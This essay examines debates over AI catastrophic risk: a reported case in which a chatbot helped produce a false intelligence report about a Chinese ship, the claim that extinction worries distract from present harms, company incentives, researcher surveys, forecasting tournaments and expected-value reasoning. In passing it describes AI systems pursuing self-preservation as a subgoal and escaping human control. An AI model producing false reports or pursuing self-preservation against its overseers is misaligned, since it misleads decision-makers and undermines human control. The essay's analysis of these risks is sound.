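In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 28 September 2026), the journalist Sam Biddle complained that the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one between nuclear powers. The danger arose when a chatbot helped produce a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender used the same case in The Guardian to argue that policymakers fixate on hypothetical superintelligence while armed forces put unreliable software to dangerous uses.

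Events in Washington give them some support. The day after Biddle's article, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. It reportedly did not cover chatbots that write intelligence reports, although CNN had revealed the ship incident 11 days earlier.

There is less evidence that fear of extinction caused this neglect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the idea in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public concern, not how officials divide their limited time and money. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to ignore the ship incident, and it would probably have been just as reluctant to discuss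 a mistake by its analysts if nobody had been worried about superintelligence.

The distraction argument's own disaster scenario should also meet the same standards of evidence. Only one of CNN's anonymous sources said that the false report almost started a war. Campbell (2026) put the claim in the headline, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, and The New Republic called it a near-miss with "World War III". Slashdot's headline dated the incident to the previous month instead of the spring. By late October, a tabloid account, RadarOnline's *AI Military Mishap Fuels Fears of Accidental Global Conflict* (2026), said fighter jets had been on their way to destroy the ship, whereas CNN's sources had described preparations to board it.

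If talk of extinction takes attention from other harms, that matters for how governments should divide their effort, but it doesn't make extinction less likely. The two sides have more in common on how to divide that effort than they usually admit, since independent checks on military AI would reduce both the errors that Biddle fears and the chance that an army gives too much control to a system it doesn't understand.

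### Who gains from the warnings

AI companies have an interest in seeming to have built something overwhelmingly powerful, because that attracts investors and generals, and because strict safety rules might burden smaller competitors more than large ones. Companies do exaggerate what their systems can do. In May 2026, for example, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had also not checked whether the agents had copied existing code, and it released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders could not test the claim.

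LeCun has made a version of the interest argument, telling an audience in Paris that the warnings let companies present themselves as ethical. Yet he told Forlini that they are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public. It is hard to hold both views fully. Calling a product powerful helps to sell it, but warning that its maker may be unable to control it probably puts many buyers off. Anthropic's warnings also turned the president against the company, which wanted his government as a customer.

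There are signs that the fear is sincere. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at the leading laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. LeCun puts this down to paranoia among followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. Sincere people can be wrong, especially when they mix mostly with others who agree with them. Many of the warnings also began outside companies. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. LeCun has a commercial interest too, since his company is developing an alternative to the technology he criticises.

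A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker profits from alarm. For example, a reader might initially think a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real. An expert with nothing to gain would warn of it with 90 percent probability if it were real and 20 percent if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 19 percent. A company that profits from alarm might warn with 90 percent probability if the danger were real and 60 percent if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 7 percent.

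A company's self-interest is a good reason to give its opinion little weight, but not to estimate the risk as lower than we did before hearing that opinion. Self-interest also matters much less when the company publishes evidence that others can check. Hugging Face's records of the July attack are equally informative whatever the motives of people at OpenAI.

### How surveys and forecasts produce their numbers

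In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15 percent replied, or 2,778 people. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures.

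Small changes in wording affected the answers. The median rose to 10 percent when the question attributed the disaster to humans' inability to control AI. If both groups held the same beliefs, it should not have risen, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The researchers were also inconsistent about timing. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so these dates should be much closer.

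People who know how to build AI do not necessarily know how to predict its effects. In a survey published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about safety. Most agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Many of the people whose risk estimates newspapers quote may never have examined the main argument for or against catastrophic risk.

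Forecasting tournaments try to get more accurate estimates by using superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier contests on questions such as whether a government would fall within a year. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together for several months. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their figures, but this barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent.

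The institute has since checked some of the shorter-term forecasts. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, had underestimated it more. That is a reason to trust their 0.38 percent figure less, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher, since AI could be better at mathematics than they expected and still pose little danger.

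In another project, the institute paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics and had them spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the figures were about 40 and 30 percent. Many of the sceptics apparently expected AI to develop slowly rather than to stay safe for ever.

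### Degrees of belief

Most of the risk figures circulating in the autumn of 2026 were personal estimates. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, repeats Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25 percent, which covered civilisation-scale disasters, including those caused by misuse. RadarOnline quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI becomes an existential threat at more than 10 percent. These estimates are not directly comparable because they refer to different events over different periods.

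The political scientist Seva Gunitsky pointed out in September that such numbers are degrees of belief, not measured odds. An insurer can say that one house in 300 burns each year because it has records of many houses, but no one has comparable records of civilisations that built superintelligence. When Hubinger says 10 percent, he is describing his confidence, and someone with the same evidence could say 1 percent without miscalculating. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called the use of such figures in policy a way of laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification".

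Scoring the forecasts cannot settle which forecaster is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so zero is perfect. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction will score 0.00001 and a forecast of 3 percent will score 0.0009, both nearly perfect. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score them. Weather forecasters also state degrees of belief, but they make thousands of forecasts, so we can check whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days when they say 30 percent.

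Degrees of belief are still useful if people treat them as a summary of an argument. Carlsmith's six steps let a critic see which premise produces the total and revise that premise when new evidence arrives. Even without estimating the probability, a government that takes no precautions is acting as if it were very low.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid numbers by describing what they regard as the median outcome. That is a sensible way to plan an economy but a poor way to prepare for disasters, which can be worth guarding against even when they are unlikely, as people do when they insure their houses against fire.

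### How much a small probability can justify

The case for acting on a small probability rests on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by AI amounts to about 31 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3 percent to about 246 million.

If a safety programme cut the lower risk by a tenth, from 0.38 to 0.342 percent, it would save an expected 3.1 million lives. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about 13 million dollars. Even at 1 million dollars per life, the programme would be worth up to 3.1 trillion dollars, about three years of American defence spending. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can therefore still support large precautions, provided they work.

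Weighing risks by the expected number of lives lost causes trouble when the stakes are almost unlimited. Some philosophers count everyone who might live in the future if humanity survives. If that is 100 trillion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives. By that reasoning, a government could justify starting a war that killed 99 million people to lower the risk by that amount. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If you give the threat even a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, you should expect to save 1,000 lives by handing it over.

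The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that slowing AI would lead to human extinction by leaving humanity without a defence against some future pandemic, the calculation would require developing AI faster. When the stakes are large enough, the answer depends entirely on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

This is a strong objection to counting trillions of future people and acting on one-in-a-million guesses. It is much weaker against the calculation for people alive now, because the probabilities in the tournament were not that small. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of everyone dying is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the experts' 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, though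 such an accident may kill nobody. The experts' figure is roughly four times that limit, and the superforecasters' is half of it. These estimates are shaky, but regulators reasonably act on probabilities of this size.

Expected value also counts against reckless precautions. A measure that saves an expected 3.1 million lives does more harm than good if it raises the chance of a war that kills 100 million people by more than about 3 percentage points. Bombing a rival's data centre could easily raise the risk that much, while screening DNA orders or testing models before release could not. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a measure restricts people who have done no harm, acts before there is evidence of damage, or bypasses normal lawmaking. That standard is compatible with taking a small risk of extinction seriously. It requires anyone proposing a drastic measure to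 show that it would reduce the danger, not just that the danger is terrible.
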